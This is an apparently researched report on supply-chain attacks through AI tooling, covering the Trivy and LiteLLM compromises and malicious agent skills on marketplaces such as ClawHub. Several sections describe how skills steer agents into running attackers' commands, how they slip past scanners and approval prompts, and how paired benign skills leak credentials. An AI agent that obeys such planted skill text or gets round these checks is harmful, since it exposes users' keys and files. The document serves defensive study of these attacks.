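Trivy is an open-source program, maintained by Aqua Security, that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in every build. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* traces the main attack to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw, which stole an access token from Trivy's build system about three weeks earlier. The bot exploited a workflow that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's privileges. The workflow was another confused deputy, though it was not a language model.

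Aqua Security replaced its credentials after disclosing the theft on March 1, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the changeover took a few days, and the attacker may have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

On March 19 a group calling itself TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions. (BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) counts 75 of 76.) A tag is a label, such as 0.34.0, that points to a version of the code, and anyone with enough access can redirect it. Projects that had not changed their settings in months therefore began to run new code. The altered add-on searched the build machine for credentials and then ran the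 usual scan.

The redirected tags probably weren't how the attack reached LiteLLM, which ran its builds on CircleCI. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, found that LiteLLM's scanning script used an ordinary Linux package manager to install the newest version of Trivy. The script would have installed the malicious version, 0.69.4, if it ran during the roughly three hours on March 19 when that version was available.

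*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names two further causes. All the build steps shared one environment, and the publishing tokens were permanently stored there. A scanner only needs to read code, but this one could also read the tokens. On March 24, the attacker used a stolen token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI.

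The evidence linking Trivy to the LiteLLM compromise is stronger than the evidence linking Khan's flaw to cline 2.3.0. LiteLLM's maintainers found the unpinned scanner in their own build, and PyPI's staff, who worked with them afterwards, also attribute the exposed token to Trivy. But Dholakia and Jaff call this their current understanding, and they had hired Google's Mandiant security team to confirm it.

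LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained code that collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's. In 1.82.7 the malware ran only if a program loaded the library's gateway component, while in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started. LiteLLM was an attractive target because programs that use it tend to have keys for several AI providers.

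This more aggressive design also exposed the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which ran the malware again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Without this mistake by the attacker, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes how it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, and how an engineer there traced the cause with help from Claude Code. An MCP plugin in the Cursor code editor had pulled in the new release as a dependency, without the engineer choosing to install it.

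### How long the March releases were available

Published figures for how long the tampered LiteLLM releases were available range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. The best figure comes from the registry's own report, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. If that period began with the first upload at 10:39 UTC, the quarantine began at about 13:11. LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes and the 46 minutes in FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* are too low.

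The longest figure seems to come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which warns anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. The affected packages had been deleted by 16:00, but PyPI had stopped distributing them nearly three hours earlier. This range is sensible for deciding which machines to check, but it overstates how long people could download the malware. Trivy 0.69.4 had a separate exposure window of about three hours, five days earlier.

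PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and used this to estimate that 40% to 50% of installations take the newest version. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 226,000 to 302,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious downloads are 39% to 53% of that, which is close to PyPI's estimate.

The number of affected organizations is much harder to estimate. One build server can download the same package many times a day, so 119,000 downloads could come from far fewer organizations. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version. But these are packages rather than organizations, and each did harm only if someone freshly installed it during those two and a half hours. The count could also understate the exposure, because it leaves out packages that depended on LiteLLM through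 another package.

### Text in one chain, credentials in the other

In Khan's chain, an attacker with no authority over Cline writes a sentence, which Claude turns into a command. The later steps are all conventional hacking. The model matters because it lets a stranger start the chain without persuading a maintainer to accept any code.

The attack on LiteLLM did not depend on deceiving a model, so even perfect protection against prompt injection would not have stopped it. The build ran the Trivy scanner as it was meant to, and PyPI accepted the upload because the token was valid. Trivy and LiteLLM were both compromised, and each gave the attacker access to the next component in the chain. KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, and telnyx, another Python package, were also compromised in connection with Trivy.

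The attacks differ in how the attacker gets in. Trivy's faulty workflow had let outsiders run code with the project's privileges, much as Cline's did, but through ordinary automation rather than a model.

In both cases, the people responsible learned of a problem and tried to revoke the exposed credentials before the harmful release. Cline deleted the wrong token, and Aqua Security left some old credentials working while it issued new ones. Revocation, like any other check, can have its own assurance gap. Cline took a page showing no active tokens as proof that the stolen one no longer worked. It now tests the old credential directly to confirm that it has been revoked.

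The table shows which step each of the main technical defenses would have stopped, assuming that Cline's attacker followed Khan's chain.

| Defense | Cline, February | LiteLLM, March |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions in the project's build | None, since the cache bypassed the lock file | Running Trivy 0.69.4 |
| Pinned versions on users' machines | Installing 2.3.0 | Installing 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 |
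| Short-lived publishing credentials | Publishing with a token stolen earlier | Publishing with a token stolen earlier |
| Users require build provenance | Installing 2.3.0 | Installing 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 |
| Model signing | None | None |

### Pinned versions

Pinning a dependency means specifying its exact version instead of accepting the newest. LiteLLM responded to the tampered March releases by pinning Trivy to version 0.69.3. Its official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) already had pinned dependencies, and the March releases did not affect people who ran it.

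Users of trivy-action who had pinned a version tag still received the malware, because the attacker moved the tags. Pinning to a commit hash is much stronger because the hash is computed from the code and its history, and changes if the code does. A publisher can also lock a release so that nobody can alter it. Trivy's maintainers turned on this GitHub feature in early March, just before publishing trivy-action 0.35.0, and that was the only tag the attacker didn't redirect.

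Even a hash verifies only the component it was computed from, though users may also rely on it for whatever that component downloads. Before April 2025, trivy-action fetched a helper called setup-trivy by a movable tag. GitHub's advisory warns that anyone who had pinned one of these older versions by hash got the genuine trivy-action, which then downloaded the malicious helper.

A lock file fixes the versions in a developer's own builds, but the installer doesn't use it when someone else installs the developer's library. As FutureSearch points out, if a library's published requirements allow any recent version of LiteLLM, new users get the latest compatible one, regardless of which version the library's developer tested.

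Pinning also delays security fixes, so people have to decide when to update their pins. PyPI recommends a minimum package age, such as three days, which also helps against invented package names. A three-day wait would have been long enough to avoid cline 2.3.0, both malicious LiteLLM versions and Trivy 0.69.4. But a rule based on a release's original date doesn't help when an attacker redirects an old tag. Waiting also works only if someone finds the malware in the meantime, and in March a bug in the malware made it easier to find. PyPI advises making exceptions for urgent security updates, so somebody must decide which updates are urgent.

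### Short-lived publishing credentials

Both attackers appear to have used tokens days after stealing them. The suspicious runs at Cline ended two weeks before the unauthorized release, and Trivy 0.69.4 was withdrawn more than four days before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Short-lived tokens would have expired by then, even if nobody had revoked them.

PyPI's system for this is called Trusted Publishing. The project tells PyPI in advance which repository and workflow may publish its package. When the workflow runs, the build service confirms the workflow's identity, and PyPI issues a token that soon expires. The project no longer has a permanent publishing token that could leak or be stolen. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March, and Cline moved to the equivalent on npm.

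This would not have blocked every version of Khan's chain. The poisoned files would run inside the workflow that publishes Cline, which is allowed to request a token. They could request one and publish immediately, though the attack would have to happen during the run. Projects therefore also need to keep untrusted code out of the publishing workflow. Cline stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and LiteLLM moved its security scans into a separate environment. PyPI also recommends that a person approve each release.

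### Signatures and build provenance

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file is unchanged since a particular party signed it. Publishers traditionally sign with a secret key, which an attacker can steal. Sigstore, a free public service, offers an alternative called keyless signing. It confirms the identity of a person or workflow, issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and records the signature in a public log. Cosign is Sigstore's tool for signing software, including Docker images.

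Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was built, including the source code and workflow that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google, defines levels of assurance for these records. The first level requires the record to exist, and the second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third requires the service to isolate builds from one another, including by preventing one build from planting false entries in a cache that another uses. A build system that met this requirement would have stopped Khan's chain at the cache.

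Provenance records link a package to the source commit and workflow run that produced it. They would have been useful against both tampered releases because the attackers bypassed the normal build. FutureSearch noticed that LiteLLM 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub, and provenance allows software to make that comparison automatically. Cline has included these records since version 2.4.0. But they help users only if the installer rejects packages without one or somebody checks. PyPI says only that a release from outside the usual workflow is likely to draw more scrutiny.

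Trivy 0.69.4 is a harder case, because the attacker triggered the project's real release pipeline. GitHub's list of malicious files includes a signature for the 0.69.4 Docker image, so the image might have passed a signature check. The advisory's instructions for confirming that an older Trivy is safe include checking the signature's date. A signature made on March 1 is reassuring because it predates the March 19 attack. A user checking 0.69.4 on the day of its release would have had no known attack date to compare against.

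Model signing applies the same methods to the files that make up a trained model, and can reveal that someone has replaced or altered them after the developer signed them. It would not have detected either attack, because nobody tampered with a model. If a malicious issue title did deceive Claude, the model was still genuine, and a signature on it would have been valid.

### A signed malicious release in October

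By autumn, LiteLLM had adopted most of these measures. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated environments, Trusted Publishing, immutable Docker tags, and signatures that let users check that an image "came from us". But on October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM uploaded to a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

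The agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes on GitHub. Someone had given them the organization owner's token, which carried all of the owner's powers. On October 10, the attacker used the master key to enter the system and took the token. The agents did nothing wrong, but they had far more authority than their task required, and an intruder could take it without deceiving any of them.

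The attacker then stole tokens belonging to two engineers and tried to change the release system so that it would build from a malicious repository. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked this, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. Normally a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this requirement earlier that week to speed up its releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the device requirement anyway, though that would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

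The malicious release went out at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI downloads stopped at 13:23, and the Docker images were gone by 14:20, after LiteLLM had woken the people with access to them. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

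The signature on 1.107.0 was genuine and correctly showed that LiteLLM's release system had produced the image. But users could infer from this that the image was safe only while LiteLLM controlled that system. Provenance records have the same limit. A record that named only the workflow would have looked normal, because the attacker used the usual one. If it had also named the repository the code came from, someone comparing it with earlier releases might have noticed that the repository had changed.

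Signing still narrows an attacker's options. In March a single stolen token was enough to publish malware, while in October the attacker needed control of the release pipeline. The attacker gained that control through one unrevoked key, which opened a system containing the owner's token. According to LiteLLM's security blog, the company has signed its releases with keyless Cosign since November 15, so it no longer has a signing key to steal. But the October attacker didn't need to steal one, because the pipeline signed the malware like any other release.

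## Malicious skills in agent skill marketplaces

An attacker can publish on a skill marketplace by opening an account, whereas the attackers who tampered with LiteLLM first had to steal credentials. ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent that cline 2.3.0 installed without users' permission. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing on ClawHub in early 2026 required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old, and no marketplace tied a skill to a verified identity.

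ClawHub shows users a skill's description, version history, download count, stars and scan results. Once a user installs the skill, the agent follows its instructions with access to the user's files, accounts and command line. Unit 42 points out that nothing separates the skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can do harm without exploiting a conventional software flaw. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using the user's authority to carry out the skill author's instructions.

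### The first wave on ClawHub

In late January 2026, the security company Koi began auditing all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated its findings. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Most posed as popular kinds of tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarizers, and 29 had names close to ClawHub's own.

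The documentation looked professional but had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. Mac users had to copy a script from a web page and paste it into Terminal, which installed AMOS, the password stealer from the December ChatGPT case. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not look inside. This is ClickFix with a skill's documentation as the lure. The malware was not in the skill, so a scanner that examined only the skill's files would not have found it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub.

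The other six skills that Koi found used different methods. Two were working search tools for a betting market, with a backdoor deep in the code that opened during an ordinary search. A supposed weather skill read the agent's configuration file and sent its contents to an outside address.

The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so their skills appeared above legitimate ones. Accurate counts can also mislead users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Some of those downloads may have happened before the malicious code was added, in which case the count that later users saw included downloads of a harmless version.

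### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious differ by a factor of more than fifty. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analyzed from OpenClaw's first weeks. After ClawHub had grown much larger, *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills there, using its own scanner, test runs and manual review. It also cites a Snyk count that covered both ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh. The lowest figure in the table comes from ClawHub's automated verdicts, which *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published as a dataset. The shares are calculated from the counts.

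| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | over 10,700 | 824 | under 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| ClawHub's verdicts, May 31 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The share probably fell as ClawHub grew, but a few bulk uploads account for much of the early total. The security company Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Many of the skills were near-copies. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, which left 193, and could confirm malicious intent in 148 of those. They also rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, and agreed on only 95.

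The counts also depend on how "malicious" is defined. ClawHub's 206 include a browser tool that advertises ways around bot detection, which may not harm the person who installs it. None of these counts shows how many people installed a malicious skill.

### What ClawHub's scanners check

In February, OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines and has a language model review the code. ClawHub automatically approved skills that the model judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, and blocked malicious ones. It rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe, since harmful instructions in plain English don't match any virus signature.

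By May 31, ClawHub had two more scanners. One looks for risky patterns in code and text, such as commands that read stored passwords. The other, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, relies partly on a language model to check whether a skill's instructions and permissions fit its stated purpose. Another model, almost always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then gave a verdict based on all three scanners' results and information about the publisher. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the scanners with one another and with that verdict. The table shows the percentage of skills each scanner flagged.

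| Scanner | All 67,453 | 41,743 judged clean | 25,504 judged suspicious | 206 judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Pattern scanner | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| None of them | 47.2% | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but in 81.9% of those cases only one did. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either of them flagged. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.7% of all skills scanned. This overlap is very small, though it is nearly three times the roughly 167 skills expected if the scanners had flagged skills independently at the same rates.

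Independent checks are valuable when each could catch the same problem. The scanners' results differ mainly because they check for different things. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, while SkillSpector checks for excessive permissions and undisclosed behavior. So for many threats, ClawHub has one relevant check rather than three. SkillSpector flagged malicious skills far less often than ordinary ones, though part of that gap could come from missing results, which the study counts as not flagged.

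The model that gave the verdicts had seen the scanners' results, so the verdicts are not ground truth and the figures are poor evidence of which scanner is right. The verdicts do not affect how often the scanners disagree with one another.

A skill can also evade detection by splitting its harmful behavior between parts that different scanners read. Zhao and colleagues describe a PowerPoint skill whose instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit. The instruction looks routine, and the script uploads whatever file it receives to an outside server, as many legitimate programs do. Only someone who reads both can see that the skill sends the user's presentations to a stranger.

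Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on skills known to be malicious or benign. The most accurate overall, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones, but no marketplace uses it. The best scanner in use missed 4.9% and flagged 17.8%. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, close to the share Zhao and colleagues found, that scanner would catch 95 and also flag about 1,760 harmless skills, so only about one warning in 20 would be about a malicious skill. With skill-vetter, it would be about one in eight. Warnings in practice are probably even less reliable, because the test left out ambiguous skills.

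In some misses, the scanner detected the malicious behavior but rated it too mild to block or dismissed it in a later review. False alarms often came from treating any sensitive operation as an attack, even when the skill's purpose required it. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub, which had grown to at least 85,130 skills by the time of this study. Users are likely to ignore warnings that appear this often.

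Other marketplaces have similar problems or, like SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, have no scanner at all. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, June 2026) reports that the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, onto 26,000 agents. In November, AIR found a real campaign. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes its altered copies of popular coding skills, each carrying a genuine, signed program that loads the attacker's library, as in the FakeAgent campaign. One copy was still on skills.sh with passes from three separate security audits.

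### TrustProbe: from skill text to a sensitive operation

Scanners examine the skill, but the harm also depends on what the agent's software does with it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a testing system, TrustProbe, and uses it to study this in 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw and Cline.

TrustProbe starts from a list of sensitive operations, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting a server. It finds each place where the agent's code performs one, then works backward through the functions that lead there. This produced 1,566 possible paths from a skill's text to a sensitive operation.

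For each path, a language model writes a test skill with a plausible task. TrustProbe puts a marker in one of the skill's fields, a string that appears nowhere else. It installs the skill in the normal way, starts a fresh session, and records every sensitive operation. A path is confirmed only if

reached ∧ tainted ∧ framed,

meaning that the operation ran, the marker was in its input, and the chain of function calls matched the predicted path. The marker's arrival proves that the skill's author could control at least part of what the operation did.

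When a test fails, TrustProbe revises the skill and tries again. Each try takes a full agent session, so it picks the most promising skill by a score:

*F* = σ + 10/(1 + *d*) − π.

Here σ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the skill exercises the intended part of the agent. The distance *d* is the number of calls between the closest point the run reached and the sensitive operation, and π rises each time TrustProbe picks the same skill or path. A model rewrites the skill's task, header, instructions or marked field, depending on where the run stalled.

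In the last step, the researchers verified the effect by looking for a concrete result, such as a file's contents in the conversation, a changed test file, or a request arriving at their own server. All 104 confirmed paths produced the intended effect. The researchers count each path as one vulnerability, so several vulnerabilities can end in the same operation.

| Type | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
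| Running an attacker's command | 49 |
| Disclosing files | 27 |
| Changing files | 22 |
| Contacting an attacker's server | 5 |
| Running injected code | 1 |

Every agent had at least one, and OpenClaw had the most, with 24. In one OpenClaw test, the user asked the agent only to use the skill and follow its instructions. The agent ran the text of one of the skill's fields as a command.

Whether this is a vulnerability is debatable, since skills exist to tell agents what to do and many legitimate ones run commands. Wang and colleagues count a case as a failure only if nobody validated the text for that operation, the user had not consented to that kind of use, and the software no longer knew where the text came from. By this standard, the fault is that nothing between the stranger's text and the command line could distinguish that text from the user's, rather than that the agent followed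 a skill. The standard seems fair, though the 104 cases would be better described as missing boundaries than as bugs.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The main tests used permissive settings with nobody approving actions, and almost none of the agents ran in a sandbox, which would have limited what they could reach. Running without a sandbox is also the default for these agents. The user always asked for the skill, so the tests don't measure how often an agent would choose a malicious skill unprompted.

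All the tests used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, and results can differ greatly between models. In a commissioned test of prompt injection described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the newest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when no extra safeguards were used. But the planted text in that test contradicted what the user wanted. A model that resists such text may still follow a malicious skill that the user has told it to use.

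### The same text as a skill and as a prompt

Wang and colleagues then removed each skill's header and pasted the rest into an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities reproduced. The text had more effect as a stranger's skill than as the user's own words, even though an agent should trust its user more than a stranger.

The models took a different route through the software or passed different input to the operation when given the pasted text, but they did not refuse it. The agents' code helps explain why. OpenClaw's standing instructions list installed skills under a heading that includes the word "mandatory" and tell the model to read and follow any that match the task. Only 1 of its 24 vulnerabilities reproduced as a prompt. Kimi Code CLI displays a notice that a skill has been activated and tells the model to follow it, and 1 of 12 reproduced. In Pochi, ordinary messages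 can reach many of the same operations, and 9 of 13 reproduced. Much of the trust in a skill therefore comes from the framework (the software around the model), which presents a stranger's text as the approved procedure for the task.

The comparison is somewhat biased against prompts because the researchers selected the 104 cases for having worked as skills. Agents behave differently from run to run, so some of the attacks would have failed on a second try even as skills. The approval tests described below give a rough idea of how many. In those tests, the researchers reran 89 of the cases as skills, and in 71 the attack either succeeded again or was stopped by an approval control. As prompts, 23 of the same 89 reproduced, so run-to-run variation may explain part of the difference, but not most of it.

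### What approval settings stopped

Eight of the 11 agents let users require approval for certain actions. Wang and colleagues replayed those agents' 89 vulnerabilities under the strictest settings that could run without a person present, so any request for approval was refused or left waiting. The attack still worked in 31 cases.

In nine of them, the user's rule covered the action but the software never checked it. Kimi Code CLI accepted rules forbidding certain actions and then failed to load them. OpenClaw checked its approval settings on two of its ways of running commands, but not on the default local one. In the other 22, the control worked as designed but did not cover the operation. In 19 of these, OpenClaw's approval rules applied to commands but not to its tools for reading and writing files. Two other agents blocked the obvious tool for running commands or searching, but another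 part of the software started its own program.

OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI account for 28 of the 31 failures. Only 3 of the 53 vulnerabilities in the other six agents survived, and none of those were in OpenCode, Cline or Mistral Vibe. Approval can evidently work as a technical barrier when every route to an operation passes through it. Reading files was the least protected operation, perhaps because designers think of it as harmless, and 14 of 20 disclosure cases survived.

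More worryingly, the audit of the agents' code found that none of the 11 agents tracked whether a command came from the user or a skill. Where the software did take a skill's involvement into account, it relaxed the checks. Qwen Code automatically approves the tools listed in a skill's header, so a skill's author can help decide which actions run without asking the user. OpenClaw has a setting that trusts any program bundled with an installed skill.

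### Exposure in real skills

To see whether ordinary skills use the same paths, Wang and colleagues ran 633 real skills from ClawHub, SkillsMP and official collections. These had no planted marker, so the researchers tracked distinctive web addresses, file names and commands from each skill. They ignored strings that appeared in more than three skills or that an agent produced without the skill. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), text from the skill reached a sensitive operation along one of the audited paths.

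This measures exposure rather than malice, so even a skill that legitimately contacts a weather service would count. It shows that an attacker who altered such a skill would often already have a working path. The researchers made small edits to copies of 15 of these skills, usually replacing a web address, and turned all 15 into complete attacks. One sent a full set of credentials to the attacker's server. The researchers chose the 15 from skills that already used a vulnerable path, so the result doesn't give a success rate for skills in general.

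### How often people approve

In the approval tests, a request for permission counted as a block because nobody was there to approve it. In practice, Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

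Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of proposed plans that users reject, but people can reject a plan just because they would prefer another. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

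The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that has replaced most of these prompts by default since August. That check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers tended to miss the same commands as the check. They caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, compared with about 16 if their refusals had been independent of it. Using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

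Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used the mode that skips them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of these, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so software should not treat them as a sign of growing trust.

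Approval is therefore a weak safeguard against a malicious skill, even when the prompt appears at the right moment. The user has already chosen the skill and expects it to run commands, and the agents that Wang and colleagues audited could not show the user that a stranger had written it. Users would have a better chance of catching a malicious request if prompts were rarer and named the skill behind each request. Limits that need no user decision, such as barring a presentation skill from the network, would also help.

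An automated check avoids reviewer fatigue, but it can misjudge whether the user consented. Anthropic's check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the material the agent has read, so a skill's text cannot influence it directly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its earlier tests, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It could easily mistake a request to follow a skill for such agreement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

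## Harmless skills and tools that do harm together

Agents can also do harm with skills written without bad intent. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such skills. The first, an "Environment Loader", reads a project's configuration file and gives the agent its contents, including API keys and access tokens. The second, a "Webhook Sender", sends whatever data it receives to a web address. Developers have ordinary reasons to want both. But when an agent uses them in the same task, it may pass the keys from the first skill to the second and send them to a stranger. Neither skill contains malicious code, so a scanner would be correct to pass each one.

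### The CRIME experiments

Zhou and colleagues built a system called CRIME to find and test such pairs. It starts from a harmful goal, such as stealing credentials, and splits it into two requirements, such as reading secrets and sending data out. It then searches 4,000 public skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, SkillHub, for pairs that meet both requirements together when neither skill could do so alone. The researchers selected 70 pairs for each of eight goals, or 560 in total. Besides stealing credentials, the goals included installing a backdoor, taking over the agent's configuration and destroying files.

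An OpenClaw agent ran the pairs in a sandbox. A trial counted as a success only if the harmful effect occurred there, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reply. With unmodified skills and a prompt that helped the agent connect them, success averaged 27.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o-mini's average was raised mainly by one goal, leaking SSH keys, which succeeded in 42.9% of cases. Its average over the other seven goals was 4.9%.

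Three scanners each passed about 98% of the selected skills. The scanners examine one skill at a time, and CRIME deliberately looked for skills that would pass, so this result is not a failure of the scanners. The assurance gap appears when a user assumes that two skills that passed separately are safe together.

### What the attacker contributes

The 27.9% figure comes from experiments in which the attacker chooses the pair of skills and writes the task, so it does not estimate the chance that two ordinary skills will leak someone's data. For credential theft, the helpful prompt has the agent review the configuration file and then use the webhook skill to run a connectivity check against a given address. The agent only has to report a pass or fail result, so if it sends the keys, it has gone beyond its instructions. For some other goals, the prompt is closer to a direct request for the harm.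 The backdoor prompt, for example, has the agent register a script that will run before every commit. An attacker who could give an agent such tasks would already have much of the user's authority.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a strictly benign prompt. For credential theft, the prompt is only a question about which settings in the file are present and which are missing. They used this kind of prompt to compare CRIME's pairs with pairs chosen in two simpler ways.

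| How the researchers chose the pair | Success, unmodified skills | Success, both skills refined |
|---|---|---|
| CRIME's matching of requirements | 17.0% | 52.3% |
| Similarity to the harmful goal | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| At random | 3.1% | 4.5% |

With unmodified skills, CRIME's pairs succeeded more than five times as often as random ones. The 3.1% rate for random pairs is probably closer to the risk for someone who installs skills for their own reasons. Even that rate could be too high, because some of the same prompts might have succeeded with one skill or none, and the paper doesn't report success rates for those cases.

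The last column comes from a second kind of attack, in which CRIME edits the skills' instructions. It tries five variations per round for up to five rounds, discards any that fail a scanner called SkillSafe, and keeps whichever gets closest to the goal. The edits are small, adding about 42 tokens on average.

Zhou and colleagues also call success under strictly benign prompts low, and conclude that refinement does not make a pair harmful unconditionally. This is hard to reconcile with the 52.3% figure. They may mean low compared with the helpful prompt, under which refined pairs reached 73.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But a pair that does harm in half of its harmless tasks is dangerous by ordinary standards. The table is more specific than the remark, so it seems best to conclude that small edits can make many well-chosen pairs harmful with little help from the prompt.

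Refined pairs are a different threat from the one this section opened with, however. Somebody has edited them to cause harm, so they are malicious skills with the harmful behavior split between two packages. The attacker would have to publish both and get the same person to install both. What the refined pairs do show is how little scanners notice, since the three scanners still passed 92% to 97% of the skills. (SkillSafe's own pass rate fell from 98.2% to 93.8%, which is odd if CRIME discarded every version that failed it. Perhaps its verdicts vary between runs.)

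### SkillReact: capabilities installed side by side

Theorems about combined capabilities establish that safe skills can form unsafe pairs, and CRIME looks for pairs that work, but neither shows how common risky pairs are among real skills. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate this using a system called SkillReact. It labels each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network, and checks combinations against a list of ten forbidden sets of capabilities. For example, reading files and sending data out together count as possible data theft. SkillReact counts any two skills installed in the same agent as a combination, even if the agent never uses both.

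Of 1,520 ClawHub skills, 869 had a forbidden set of capabilities on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of these the two skills' combined capabilities included a forbidden set. That percentage is an upper bound, because SkillReact assigns capabilities by matching text and can count a phrase like "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill uses credentials.

To correct for this, a human reviewer checked 200 matches, 20 for each forbidden set. The reviewer upheld 18.2% of them, weighted by how common each set is (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). This projects to about 4% of all pairs, assuming that when a pair matches several forbidden sets, the matches are all real or all false. The estimate also depends on the judgment of one person, who had already seen two language models' verdicts on the matches.

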